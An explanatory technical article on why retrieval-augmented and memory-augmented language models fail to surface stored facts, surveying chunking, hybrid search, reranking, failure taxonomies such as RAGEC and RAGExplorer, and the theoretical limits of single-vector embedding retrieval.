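# How retrieval-augmented and memory-augmented language models fail to surface stored facts, and how the failures are classified

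## How a stored fact reaches an answer, and where it can be lost

A large language model learns to write text by training on an enormous quantity of it. Its knowledge is stored in numerical parameters that stop changing when training ends, so the model alone has no access to a hospital's internal guidelines or to what a user told it last month. Developers work around this by storing text outside the model and placing the relevant pieces in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. A memory system saves facts from earlier conversations or tasks and adds some of them to later prompts.

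A retrieval-augmented or memory-augmented system can hold the right fact and still give a wrong answer. The search may rank the fact a few places too low to reach the model, or the model may read the fact and answer something else. These failures look the same to the user but need different repairs. A better prompt cannot help if the model never received the fact. A better search engine may help in that case, but not if the software deleted the sentence while adding the text to the store.

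Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, distinguish RAG from memory systems by whether the system writes to its store. RAG typically reads from a fixed collection and keeps no state between questions, while a memory system keeps adding to its store and revising it. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Learning to Remember*, say that a very long prompt is not a memory, because memory also requires decisions about what to keep, correct and delete. Each of these decisions can also cause a fact to be lost.

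### Through a RAG system

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether models admit what they do not know. Its collection, built from the pages of the Minecraft Wiki, an encyclopedia of the video game, includes the fact that cave spiders are afraid of armadillos.

Their software first cut 2,642 pages into 11,612 chunks, the pieces that a system stores and searches as units. Each chunk had at most 1,500 characters, overlapped its neighbour by 250, and began with the page title, so a passage that refers to an animal only as "they" still identifies it. Without such precautions, cutting can destroy a fact. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut paragraphs without overlap and discarded the shortest pieces. With chunks of 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 23 of 500 test questions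 lost their answer before any search took place, compared with 3 at 140 tokens.

The system then indexes the chunks, usually in two forms. For embedding search, also called dense search, a model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The system embeds the question too and looks for the chunks with the highest cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A question about making a spider run away can therefore match a passage about what scares it. Embedding search is weaker on exact terms such as item names, which an embedding may not represent precisely.

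BM25 scores a chunk by counting the question's words in it, without considering their meaning. For each word, it multiplies a weight, which is larger for words that appear in fewer chunks, by a count score, which rises with the word's occurrences in the chunk and then levels off. At DeclineCraft's settings, in a chunk of average length, the count score is 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two and 2.17 for ten, and it never exceeds 2.5. The same number of occurrences scores lower in a longer chunk. The armadillo question also says that the player is sneaking on a slime block and suffering from poison, so chunks containing those words gain points even if they have nothing to do with what scares a spider.

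Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results. In DeclineCraft, each method returns its 20 best chunks, and a chunk's merged score is the sum of 1/(60 + r) over the lists it appears on, where r is its rank on each list. Using ranks avoids comparing cosine values with BM25 scores, which have no common scale. But the formula ranks every chunk on both lists above every chunk on only one. A chunk in 20th place on both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, while a chunk that BM25 puts first and embedding search misses scores 1/61, about 0.016. If five chunks appear on both lists, a fact that only keyword search can find cannot reach the top five.

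The system in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), an entry to a public evaluation of search systems, used the same approach at a very different scale. It cut about 563 million documents into 922 million chunks and merged BM25 and embedding results by the same formula. At that size it searched the embeddings with an approximate method, which is faster but not guaranteed to find the closest chunks.

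The system then keeps the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top k; DeclineCraft uses k = 5. Before this cutoff, some pipelines use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the candidates. It usually ranks them more accurately than the first search, but it can reorder only the candidates it receives, so if it receives 20, a chunk that the first search ranked 21st stays lost.

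Packing, which fits the surviving chunks into the prompt, can also drop evidence. The pipeline in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) limits the context to 1,200 tokens because much larger contexts could make the answers worse.

The armadillo fact was not lost in any of these steps. Its passage was the top search result, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, replied that the context did not contain the answer.

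### Through a memory system

Memory systems often fail earlier, because they seldom store the user's exact words. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a test built around the operations of summarising, storing and retrieving, gives the example of a user who mentions being deathly allergic to peanuts. The system may shorten this to "allergic to peanuts", which is true but omits the severity, leaving no good basis for answering a later question about whether a trace of peanut is tolerable.

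After summarising, the system compares the new record with those it already holds. In Mem0, one of the systems in the test, a language model decides whether to add, update or delete a record. It may keep "Dan likes pizza" after Dan has stopped liking it, or reject "Dan likes burgers" by wrongly treating it as a contradiction of the pizza record.

Updates continue for as long as the system runs, so a fact that was stored correctly can be lost months later. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference that a system saves correctly and then overwrites, with the wrong answer appearing far from the faulty step. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a merge kept every word of a fact but put it in a longer record that the search no longer returned. It attributes these failures to the update, because splitting the record again restores the answer.

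From there the path resembles RAG. The system searches its records, often by embedding, and passes the top k to the model, which answers. Jiang and colleagues offer a rule for finding where a fact was lost that works for both designs. A stage is faulty if its input contains a needed fact and its output does not, and the earliest faulty stage is the source of the failure. They applied the rule to 467 wrong answers from a memory system for conversations that include images, replacing each stage's output with a correct one to see whether the answer became correct. This located the source in 394 cases, with 34% in retrieval, 18% in the first writing to memory, 10% in updating and 38% in answering. The system used a small model with 4 billion parameters, and the shares could be quite different in other systems.

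### Measuring the search

Two numbers describe how well a search did. Recall@k is the share of the needed pieces of evidence that appear in the top k. Precision@k is the share of the top k that is relevant:

- recall@k = needed pieces in the top k / all needed pieces
- precision@k = relevant pieces in the top k / k

Suppose one chunk holds the answer, the search ranks it 7th, and only the top 5 chunks go to the model (k = 5). Recall@5 is 0/1 = 0, and the model never receives the fact even though it is in the store. Raising k to 10 gives a recall@10 of 1, but precision@10 is only 1/10 if the other nine chunks are irrelevant. If a question needs two facts, ranked 2nd and 7th, recall@5 is 1/2, and the question may still be unanswerable.

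Raising k, the number of chunks retrieved, never lowers recall, but it can make answers worse. In Muthyam's experiments, going from two chunks to five raised the share of questions with at least one chunk from the right paragraph from 73% to 83%. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 0.51 at two chunks to 0.54 at three, then fell to 0.43 at five. That fall probably overstates the general problem, because the answering model was small and old, it read at most 512 tokens, and the prompt placed the question after the passages, where truncation could cut it off. In DeclineCraft, the average accuracy of eight much larger models rose from 70.4% with five chunks to 72.2% with ten, but the models became slightly worse at reporting that an answer was missing.

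### Never stored, not delivered, not used

A wrong answer can come from three situations, and DeclineCraft has an example of each.

The system may never have stored the fact. For example, one question is about how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the wiki page for that item appeared in July 2025 and the collection stops in March. The search returns pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, so the best possible reply is that the collection doesn't contain the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B instead answered that no such item existed and that it would give 0 points; the true figure is 4. In memory systems, this category includes write-time loss, where the software drops or distorts a fact from the conversation when saving it.

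A fact can also be in the store but not reach the model. For 9% of DeclineCraft's 700 answerable questions, the five chunks that the search returned did not include the chunk the question was based on. Another chunk may have contained the same fact, so the true loss is perhaps a little smaller.

In a use failure, the model has the fact in its context but still answers wrongly, as in the armadillo example. Gemini 2.5 Flash was unusually cautious in that setting, attempting only 78.7% of the answerable questions.

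To find where a fact was lost, an investigator checks the store, then the retrieved passages, then the answer. Garg and colleagues automate this with a language model. Checking only wrong answers misses some losses. A right answer is weak evidence that the stored fact reached the model, because the model may have learned the fact in training. Without any search, the models in DeclineCraft averaged 24.3% accuracy on the answerable questions.

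Researchers also classify the same failure differently. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts a memory stored in too little detail as a retrieval failure, along with memories that the search missed. Jiang and colleagues' rule counts such a memory as a writing error, so the two studies' percentages for "retrieval failure" measure different things.

### Older work on the same problem

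Psychologists separated storage from access long before these systems existed. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played recorded word lists to Toronto high-school students and analysed the recall of 929 of them. The lists included category names, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". At the test, half the students had the category names on their sheets and half had blank lines. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126%. Both groups had learned the words under identical conditions, so the students without the names must have had many of the missing words in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible, and the category names made them accessible, rather like a better search query.

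At a summer workshop in 2003, 28 people spent over 1,000 hours examining the results of six research search engines to find out why they failed. *Why current IR engines fail* (Buckley, 2004; IR is information retrieval) summarises the work, and a 2009 article by Buckley with the same title gives the details. On 39 of the 45 topics, nearly all the systems failed for the same reason, although the participants had expected each to fail in its own way. Often the systems stressed one part of the request and neglected another. For a request about stolen or forged art, every system would have done much better by giving more weight to the word "art". Buckley sorted the failures into categories alone, after the analysis had ended, and warned that 100 experts would produce 100 different sets of categories.

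### Four kinds of failure

One taxonomy of errors in document question answering has sixteen types, but four broader categories cover most of the ways a system fails when it has the fact stored.

In a ranking error, the gold evidence (the passage that contains the answer) is in the store but ranks below the cutoff. For example, the passage may be at rank 7 when the system retrieves only the top five (k = 5). Searching further down the list reveals the error, and the diagnostic method of Jiang and colleagues searches as far as rank 50.

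A granularity mismatch occurs when the stored unit is too large, too small or too stripped of context for the question. Muthyam's discarded scraps were too small, while the merged records in MemDoctor were too large. A single fact has little influence on the embedding of a long text, so after merging, the embedding of a question about that fact is no longer close to the record's embedding.

A distracting passage is related to the question but does not answer it, and it draws the model towards a wrong answer. DeclineCraft gives the example of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the game's makers added after the collection's cutoff. After one search, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B correctly said that the answer was missing. After further searches returned the page on the Magma Cube, the model answered as though the two creatures were the same. The store lacked the fact in this example, but Jiang and colleagues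 also count cases in which the gold evidence is in the prompt and other records lead the model to a wrong answer.

Context is conflicting when the retrieved passages support different answers to the same question. In a memory system, this usually happens because a fact has changed. For example, Dan liked pizza in spring but hates it by autumn, and the search returns both records. Zhou and colleagues found that systems with no procedure for retiring old records return outdated facts. If the search returns only the spring record, the prompt contains no conflict, and the model has no sign that the record is out of date.

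## Sixteen error types found in a document question-answering system

Later classifications of RAG failures build on a list in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, January 2024). Software engineers at Deakin University in Australia compiled the list from three of their own projects. Cognitive Reviewer ranks the papers that PhD students upload for literature reviews and answers questions about them. AI Tutor answers students' questions from course material, including video transcripts, and began a pilot in a unit with 200 students in October 2023. The third project was a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 1,000 biomedical questions from a collection of research papers. The team read every answer that grading software had marked wrong and a sample of those it had marked correct.

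They arrived at seven failure points:

1. Missing content: no document holds the answer, and the model answers anyway.
2. Missed top-ranked documents: a document holds the answer but ranks below the cutoff.
3. Not in context: the search finds the document, but the step that trims the results to fit the prompt drops it.
4. Not extracted: the prompt contains the answer and the model misses it, typically because of noise or contradictions around it.
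5. Wrong format: the model ignores an instruction, for example to answer with a table.
6. Incorrect specificity: the answer is too general or too detailed for the user.
7. Incomplete: the answer leaves out information that was in the prompt.

In points 2, 3, 4 and 7, the system holds the fact but the user doesn't get it. The list has no counts, so readers can't tell from it which failures are common. Barnett and colleagues discuss chunk size as a design problem, but they don't include badly split text among the seven points.

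### A list sorted by stage

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) argued in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* that earlier lists of errors came from simple pipelines and so missed errors that arise before the model starts writing. At Layer 6 AI in Toronto, they built a pipeline closer to those that companies use. It splits documents into 128-token chunks that overlap by 25 tokens and retrieves eight chunks by embedding search. A reranker then passes the best five to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

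They ran the pipeline on DragonBall, a public test set that covers finance, law and medicine. Its questions concern particular companies, court cases and patients, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and marked 832 of the 3,108 English answers (26.8%) wrong.

Leung and colleagues group the errors by the stage that causes them. The last two columns of the table show how many wrong answers their automatic classifier assigned to each type, first for the original pipeline and then for a repaired one.

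| Stage | Type | What goes wrong | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | Chunks are too small or fragmented | 0 | 0 |
| Chunking | Underchunking | Chunks are too large and mix topics | 32 | 10 |
| Chunking | Context mismatch | A cut separates a statement from what it refers to | 207 | 78 |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The search does not return the needed chunks | 229 | 122 |
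| Retrieval | Low relevance | The returned chunks are only loosely related | 33 | 8 |
| Retrieval | Semantic drift | The chunks match keywords but not the intent | 0 | 0 |
| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a needed chunk | 53 | 28 |
| Reranking | Low precision | The reranker promotes irrelevant chunks | 6 | 0 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The model should decline but answers | 6 | 5 |
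| Generation | Fabricated content | The answer has no support in the chunks | 34 | 53 |
| Generation | Parametric overreliance | The model uses what it learned in training instead of the chunks | 4 | 0 |
| Generation | Incomplete answer | The answer is correct but lacks critical details | 17 | 26 |
| Generation | Misinterpretation | The model misreads the chunks | 178 | 164 |
| Generation | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but beside the question | 14 | 8 |
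| Generation | Chronological inconsistency | The model confuses dates or their order | 3 | 13 |
| Generation | Numerical error | The model miscalculates or misreports a quantity | 16 | 19 |

Missed retrieval and low recall are both ranking errors, at different cutoffs. The three chunking types are granularity mismatches, as when a passage about typhoons says "the country" without naming the Philippines. Low relevance and low precision often describe distracting passages. No type covers passages that contradict each other, and Leung and colleagues deliberately excluded faults in the document collection from their scheme.

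One example of missed retrieval is a question about the large-scale financing of Vanguard Media Group in 2019 and Energex Corp. in 2021. All the top-ranked chunks concerned only one of the two companies. The model answered that Vanguard had acquired a film studio for $200 million, which isn't financing. In the reference answer, Vanguard raised $100 million and Energex also carried out large-scale financing. A single embedding represents the whole question, so chunks that match one half of it well can fill all of the top eight places.

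The failure came one step later, at reranking, when the question was whether H. Price or G. Torres had received the longer prison sentence. The search returned the chunk with Price's sentence, but the reranker placed it too low for it to reach the model. The model answered that Torres's sentence was longer, at four years, and added that the context didn't mention Price's. Price had received eight years. The model also made its own mistake by comparing the two sentences when its context included only one. Leung and colleagues say that error types often occur together in this way because early errors cause later ones.

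### How the program assigns blame

Sorting hundreds of wrong answers by hand is slow, so Leung and colleagues wrote a classifier called RAGEC. It first needs to know which chunks hold the answer, and DragonBall identifies only the document. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, therefore reads all the chunks of that document ten times and picks the ones that the question requires. A chunk counts as gold evidence if the model picks it more than eight times. RAGEC then works backwards through the pipeline:

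1. If more than half of the gold chunks reached the answering model, the error belongs to generation. It also belongs there if the document yielded no gold chunks, because the question is then probably unanswerable.
2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped any gold chunk that the search had returned, the error belongs to reranking.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini lists the concepts in the question and checks whether the gold chunks mention them. If they mention fewer than 80%, the error belongs to chunking, since the cutting has probably separated the answer from the words that would have found it.
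4. Whatever remains belongs to retrieval.

Suppose each fact in the two examples sits in one chunk. For the sentencing question, one of the two gold chunks reached the model. That is not more than half, so RAGEC checks the reranker next, finds that it dropped Price's chunk, and stops there. For the financing question, at most one of the two gold chunks reached the model, and the reranker dropped neither. If the gold chunks name the companies, the years and the financing, RAGEC labels the error as retrieval.

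The halfway threshold exists because several chunks may repeat the same fact, so the model may not need all of them. But the rule counts chunks without checking which facts they contain. If two chunks had stated Torres's sentence and one had stated Price's, two of the three gold chunks would have reached the model, and RAGEC would have attributed the failure to generation even though Price's sentence was missing.

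Once it has a stage, RAGEC asks GPT-4o-mini ten times which type within that stage fits best and takes the most frequent reply.

### Where people and the program disagree

Leung and colleagues checked by hand 406 of the answers marked wrong and confirmed that 377 were wrong. For each of those, they chose the earliest stage that had failed, then one or more error types within it. They did the labelling themselves because it requires knowing what every stage does. RAGEC chose the same stage in 218 of the 377 cases (57.8%).

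| Stage chosen by people | RAGEC: chunking | RAGEC: retrieval | RAGEC: reranking | RAGEC: generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

People attributed 43% of the errors to retrieval and 25% to generation, while RAGEC attributed 34% and 32%. The largest disagreement is over 40 errors that people labeled as retrieval failures and RAGEC labeled as generation failures. Only about half of RAGEC's generation labels (62 of 122) match the human labels, so a developer who relied on RAGEC would put too much effort into the model and too little into retrieval.

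The rules probably explain part of this. People looked for the earliest fault, while RAGEC starts at the end of the pipeline and stops once more than half of the evidence has arrived. Errors caused by the missing chunks are then attributed to the model. The treatment of unanswerable questions may have a similar effect. Leung and colleagues illustrate low precision, a reranking error, with a question about which stock exchange lists Retail Emporium. The documents don't contain the answer, and irrelevant chunks about New York led the model to name the New York Stock Exchange. If GPT-4o-mini finds no gold chunks for such a question, the first rule classifies the failure as a generation error, whereas Leung and colleagues classify it as a reranking error.

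The 57.8% agreement is about twice the 28% expected if two labellers assigned stages at random in the proportions of the table. The alternatives that Leung and colleagues tried did worse. Giving GPT-4o-mini everything at once and asking for one of the sixteen types produced 41.1% agreement on the stage, slightly less than always answering "retrieval" would. Checking the stages in forward order, from chunking to generation, produced 47.5% and identified no chunking errors correctly. At the chunking step, the model had no information about the search or the answer, and a badly cut chunk is hard to recognise without seeing its effects.

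RAGEC chose the same error type as people only 40.3% of the time, although it chose the same type in at least seven of its ten runs for 85% of the 832 errors. Repeating the question therefore measures the model's consistency but gives little evidence of its accuracy. People often chose missed retrieval, while RAGEC overused context mismatch, so the table's count of 207 context mismatches is probably too high.

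Each stage's share of the errors also depends heavily on the collection. On CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages already divided into self-contained paragraphs, RAGEC assigned 76% of 1,222 errors to generation and none to chunking. On the Chinese half of DragonBall, reranking caused 31% of the errors, compared with 7% in English. The search model and the reranker were the same in both languages, but the chunk size and the prompt differed.

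### Repairing the pipeline

In the table's original counts, chunking accounts for 239 of the 832 errors, or 28.7% (the paper prints 29.7%, which doesn't match its counts). Retrieval accounts for 31.5%, reranking for 7.1% and generation for 32.7%.

Context mismatch was the main chunking error, so Leung and colleagues replaced fixed-length cuts with cuts at sentence boundaries, keeping chunks about the same size. Missed retrieval and low recall were the main search and reranking errors, so they also raised the number of chunks the search returns and the number the model receives. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, and the share of correct answers rose from 73% to 83%.

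Chunking errors fell by 63%, to 88. Retrieval errors fell from 262 to 130, and reranking errors from 59 to 28. These drops are probably too large for RAGEC's mislabelling to explain them all, and the fall in the total number of errors doesn't depend on the stage labels.

But both changes were made together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one helped. The new cutting method may have reduced chunking errors, but the longer list of results could have reduced them too, since the missing half of a badly cut fact may be in a ninth-ranked chunk that the shorter list left out. Testing each change separately would have settled this.

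Generation errors rose from 272 to 288, and their share of the total rose from 32.7% to 53.9%, mostly because other errors fell. The count may have risen because some questions that used to fail for lack of evidence now receive it but still get a wrong answer, so they count as generation errors instead. Another possible cause is that the longer prompts confuse a small model. Fabricated content rose from 34 to 53 and confused dates from 3 to 13, while misinterpretation fell from 178 to 164. These changes fit either explanation, and distinguishing between them would require tracking individual questions from the old pipeline to the new one.

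### Other checks, other labels

*RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for following questions in this way. The tool runs two versions of a pipeline on the same questions and charts how many moved from each label to another. The 2,556 test questions are about news articles, and most require evidence from several. The dataset marks the exact sentences needed, so the tool can measure how much of the evidence the pipeline retrieved.

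RAGExplorer labels wrong answers using Barnett and colleagues' seven failure points. For each wrong answer, it first checks whether the question was unanswerable, then whether the output had the wrong format. It then works forward from the search results. If the candidates returned by the search contain less than 70% of the evidence sentences, the failure is "missed top-ranked documents". If they contain enough but the final prompt holds less than 70%, it is "not in context". The tool attributes the remaining failures to the model. It labels them "not extracted" if the prompt held all the evidence, and leaves the rest to an LLM judge, a language model that labels errors. Tian and colleagues chose 70% because pipelines often answered correctly with only part of the evidence.

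Applied to the same failures, the rules of RAGEC and RAGExplorer can give different labels. In these hypothetical cases, each needed fact is one sentence in its own chunk:

| Failure | RAGEC | RAGExplorer |
|---|---|---|
| Three facts needed; the search finds all three, the reranker passes on two | Generation, since 2 of 3 is more than half | Not in context, since 67% is below 70% |
| Two facts needed; the search finds one, the reranker drops it | Reranking, since it dropped a gold chunk | Missed top-ranked documents, since the search found only 50% |
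| The collection has no answer, and the model gives one | Generation | Missing content |

The threshold causes the difference in the first row, and the order of the checks causes the difference in the second. RAGExplorer's labels in those two rows agree with the rule of Jiang and colleagues, which assigns a failure to the earliest stage that lost a needed fact. *RECTIFY* (2026), a tool for repairing RAG systems, uses another order, checking abstention first, then retrieval, grounding and generation. It divides these four families into 23 categories and links each category to a repair template, because a retrieval failure may call for reranking, a broader search or different chunks.

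Tian and colleagues' case studies show what the labels can add to an overall score. An engineer compared chunks that overlapped their neighbours with chunks that didn't, and found nearly identical accuracy, but the version without overlap had fewer "missed top-ranked documents" and more "not in context". Its search found more of the evidence but ranked the extra evidence too low to reach the prompt. The engineer proposed adding a reranker, which the study didn't test. In another case, the largest embedding model and reranker together scored 55%, while much smaller versions of both scored 59%. The larger pair left more evidence out of the prompt, and the engineer concluded that the bigger embedding model returned many similar chunks that confused the reranker. Each case records one person's observations, made with the tool's help, and a four-point difference on one dataset is modest. One of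 the four experts who evaluated the tool found the definitions of the failure points confusing, even though he worked on language models professionally.

### More than one label for an answer

RAGEC and RAGExplorer each assign one main cause to a wrong answer. *Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare* (Apawti, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, allows several causes per answer. It tests a system that answers from the guidelines of the Dutch college of general practitioners, using about 195 factual questions and about 195 clinical ones, which describe a patient. The ten failure types come mostly from earlier taxonomies. Each has its own test, usually a threshold on a score that an LLM judge assigns.

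On the factual questions, 137 answers (71%) had no failures. The most common failure was fabricated content, in 27 answers (14%). On the clinical questions, only 75 answers (39%) had no failures, and the most common failure was missed retrieval, in 61 answers (31%). Apawti suggests that patients' symptoms match the guidelines poorly because the guidelines are organised around diagnoses, treatments and decision criteria.

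The number of fabricated answers roughly doubled, from 27 on the factual questions to 58 on the clinical ones. Most of the increase was in answers that also had missed retrieval, which rose from 12 to 38. Fabrication also became more common where the search had found most of the evidence, rising from 15 of about 175 factual answers (9%) to 20 of about 134 clinical ones (15%). A scheme with one label per answer would have hidden one of the two faults in each of the 38 clinical answers that had both, and the order of its checks would have determined which one.

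The clinical figure for missed retrieval may be too high. The test flags an answer if the retrieved text supports fewer than 80% of the claims in the reference answer. Clinical questions ask partly for a judgement, which, as Apawti notes, doesn't appear in the retrieved text. The 80% threshold allows for this, but a reference answer with a lot of judgement in it could still make a good search fail the test. The project lasted about ten weeks, which left little time to check the judge's labels by hand, so the contrast between the two sets is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

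Looking for failures only among wrong answers can also miss faults. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, examined 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines and recorded whether each stage had done its job, whatever the final answer. At least one stage was faulty in 37% of the runs, and more than a third of those runs still gave a correct answer. In one of their examples, an employee asks a company chatbot what GDPR, the European data protection law, stands for. The search misses the section that defines it, but the model answers correctly from its training. The same fault would cause a wrong answer to a question about the company's own procedures.

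Among the 357 runs with wrong answers, 71% had a fault before the model began to write. Naveed and colleagues' tool, RAGLog, looks for such faults in a pipeline's logs without reference answers, which developers rarely have for real users' questions. It scored 0.73 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. Two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, scored 0.58 and 0.52 on the same logs and missed more than half of the faulty stages. When the researchers inserted faults themselves, the agents scored 0.80 and 0.82, close to RAGLog's 0.84. Inserted faults are apparently easier to spot than natural ones, so a tool tested only on inserted faults may look better than it is.

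### Where a fault arises and how it works

A stage label shows a developer where to look but not what to change. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, October 2026) classifies causes separately by location and mechanism. A cause can arise in retrieval, in generation or in the combination of components, and the scheme lists six mechanisms for retrieval, four for generation and three for combinations. It describes the parts of a pipeline and includes mechanisms that help as well as ones that harm, so it can't replace a label for an individual wrong answer.

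The combination category has no equivalent among Leung and colleagues' stages. Levy and colleagues tested three retrieval improvements separately and estimated that together they would raise a standard ranking-quality score by 47%, but a pipeline that combined them gained 17%. They attribute part of the shortfall to overlap between components, since a reranker already removes some of the poor results that another improvement was meant to remove. No stage in such a pipeline is broken, so a search for the earliest fault would find nothing.

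Two of their worked examples would count as missed retrieval in Leung and colleagues' scheme. In one, a user asks whether aspirin reduces the risk of colorectal cancer. A pipeline with a small embedding model and no keyword search ranked the right passage 14th, outside its top ten, behind passages on aspirin and heart disease. The passage used the word "chemoprevention", which the embedding model placed far from "reduce the risk". A pipeline with a larger embedding model, BM25 and a reranker ranked it second.

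The other question concerns a 1918 silent film shot in an unnamed borough. The system asks a model to draft hypothetical answers, then searches for passages that resemble them. One draft correctly named Fort Lee, New Jersey, which led the system to the right passage, one that plain embedding search had missed. Another draft named Brooklyn, and a passage about Brooklyn ranked above the right one. The film search needed a reranker to filter its results, whereas the aspirin search needed an additional way of finding text.

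## Ranking errors: the LIMIT test of embedding search

The search failed on Leung and colleagues' financing question because one embedding had to represent a question about two companies. A document's embedding is a similar compromise, because one list of numbers represents everything in the text. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examined whether one embedding per document can be enough, however well developers train the model. Embedding models make ranking errors on the paper's dataset, LIMIT, even though its questions need no reasoning and share their key word with the right documents.

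### Which documents one vector can return together

The simplest possible embedding is a single number. Suppose documents A, B and C have numbers in increasing order, and the system scores each document by multiplying its number by the query's number. If the query's number is positive, the documents rank C, B, A, and if it is negative, they rank A, B, C. B is always in the top two, so no amount of training can make the system return A and C as the top two, even when a user asks a question that only those two documents answer.

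If each embedding has only two numbers, a search over three documents can return any pair as its top two results, but a search over four cannot. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so each document can be treated as a point on a circle, and a query's top results are the points on one side of a straight line. If three points are equally spaced, a line can separate any two from the third. With four points, no line can separate two opposite points from the other two, so no query can return an opposite pair as its top two.

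Weller and colleagues generalise this by writing a search task as a relevance matrix, a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. An entry is 1 if the document is relevant to the query and 0 if it is not. Changing every 0 to −1 gives the sign matrix. An embedding model produces a table of scores with the same shape. Each score is the dot product of the query's embedding and the document's embedding, calculated by multiplying the two position by position and adding up the results.

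The rank of a table of scores is the smallest embedding dimension (the length of the lists) that can produce it. The sign rank of a sign matrix is the smallest rank of any table that is positive wherever the matrix has 1 and negative wherever it has −1. If d is the smallest dimension in which every query scores its relevant documents above all the others, then

sign rank − 1 ≤ d ≤ sign rank

The upper bound holds because a table with the right signs scores relevant documents above zero and all others below it. For the lower bound, suppose that some embeddings rank everything correctly. Each query then has a cutoff between the scores of its relevant documents and those of the rest. Subtracting that cutoff from every score in the query's row gives a table with the right signs and raises the rank by at most 1. The three documents above, with one query for each pair, have sign rank 2, so the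 dimension must be 1 or 2. It cannot be 1, because on a line no query can score both outer documents above the middle one.

Matrices can have arbitrarily high sign rank, so for every embedding dimension there is a search task that no model of that dimension can do perfectly.

### Why pairs should be easy

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, use an older theorem to show that if no query has more than k relevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents. It is therefore possible to return every pair of documents with five dimensions.

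The construction is short. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document j the embedding (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). For a query that should return documents p and r, use the five coefficients of the polynomial

−((x − p)² − ¼) · ((x − r)² − ¼)

The dot product with document j is then the polynomial's value at x = j, which is positive only when j is p or r. When p = 1 and r = 3, the first four documents score 0.94, −0.56, 0.94 and −6.56. Documents 1 and 3 therefore rank highest, a pair that could never be returned with the documents on a line.

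In practice the construction fails because the scores lie too close together. With 50,000 documents the last coordinate reaches about 6 × 10¹⁸, and scaling every embedding to length 1 makes the differences between scores tiny. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) derives the margin that the construction guarantees, meaning the distance between the scores and the cutoff. For pairs from 50,000 documents, this margin is about 7 × 10⁻²¹. Computers usually store embeddings with about seven significant digits, which is too few to separate scores this close.

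In the later version of their paper, Weller and colleagues moved the sign-rank argument to an appendix and put in its place a bound that includes the margin:

d ≥ log C / log(1 + 1/m)

Here m is the margin and C is the number of different sets of k documents that can be the correct results for a query. For pairs drawn from 50,000 documents, C is about 1.25 billion. At a margin of 0.35, roughly the largest possible for pairs, the bound gives d ≥ 16. Bangachev and colleagues prove a slightly stronger bound. They also show that a dimension proportional to k · log(n/k), where n is the number of documents, is enough for the best margin, so the required dimension grows slowly as the collection grows. Current models have roughly 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, so neither bound explains why they would fail on pairs.

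Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit experimentally. They removed language from the problem by giving every document and query its own adjustable vector. The queries covered every possible pair of documents, and an optimiser moved the vectors to make each query's pair rank first. The researchers added documents until the optimiser failed.

| Dimension | Documents at which the optimiser failed |
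|---|---|
| 5 | 14 |
| 12 | 47 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 32 | 296 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits these points closely. Extrapolated, it gives about 500,000 documents at 512 dimensions, 4 million at 1,024 and 250 million at 4,096. Weller and colleagues regard this as the best case, since a real model cannot adjust its vectors to the test answers. But the extrapolation runs from 45 dimensions to 4,096. The polynomial construction also handles any number of documents in five dimensions, so the five-dimensional row shows that the optimiser misses solutions. Bangachev and colleagues found that another training objective, the sigmoid loss, solves the task with far fewer dimensions. The curve therefore gives the number of documents one training method can handle, which can be fewer than geometry allows.

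### The LIMIT dataset

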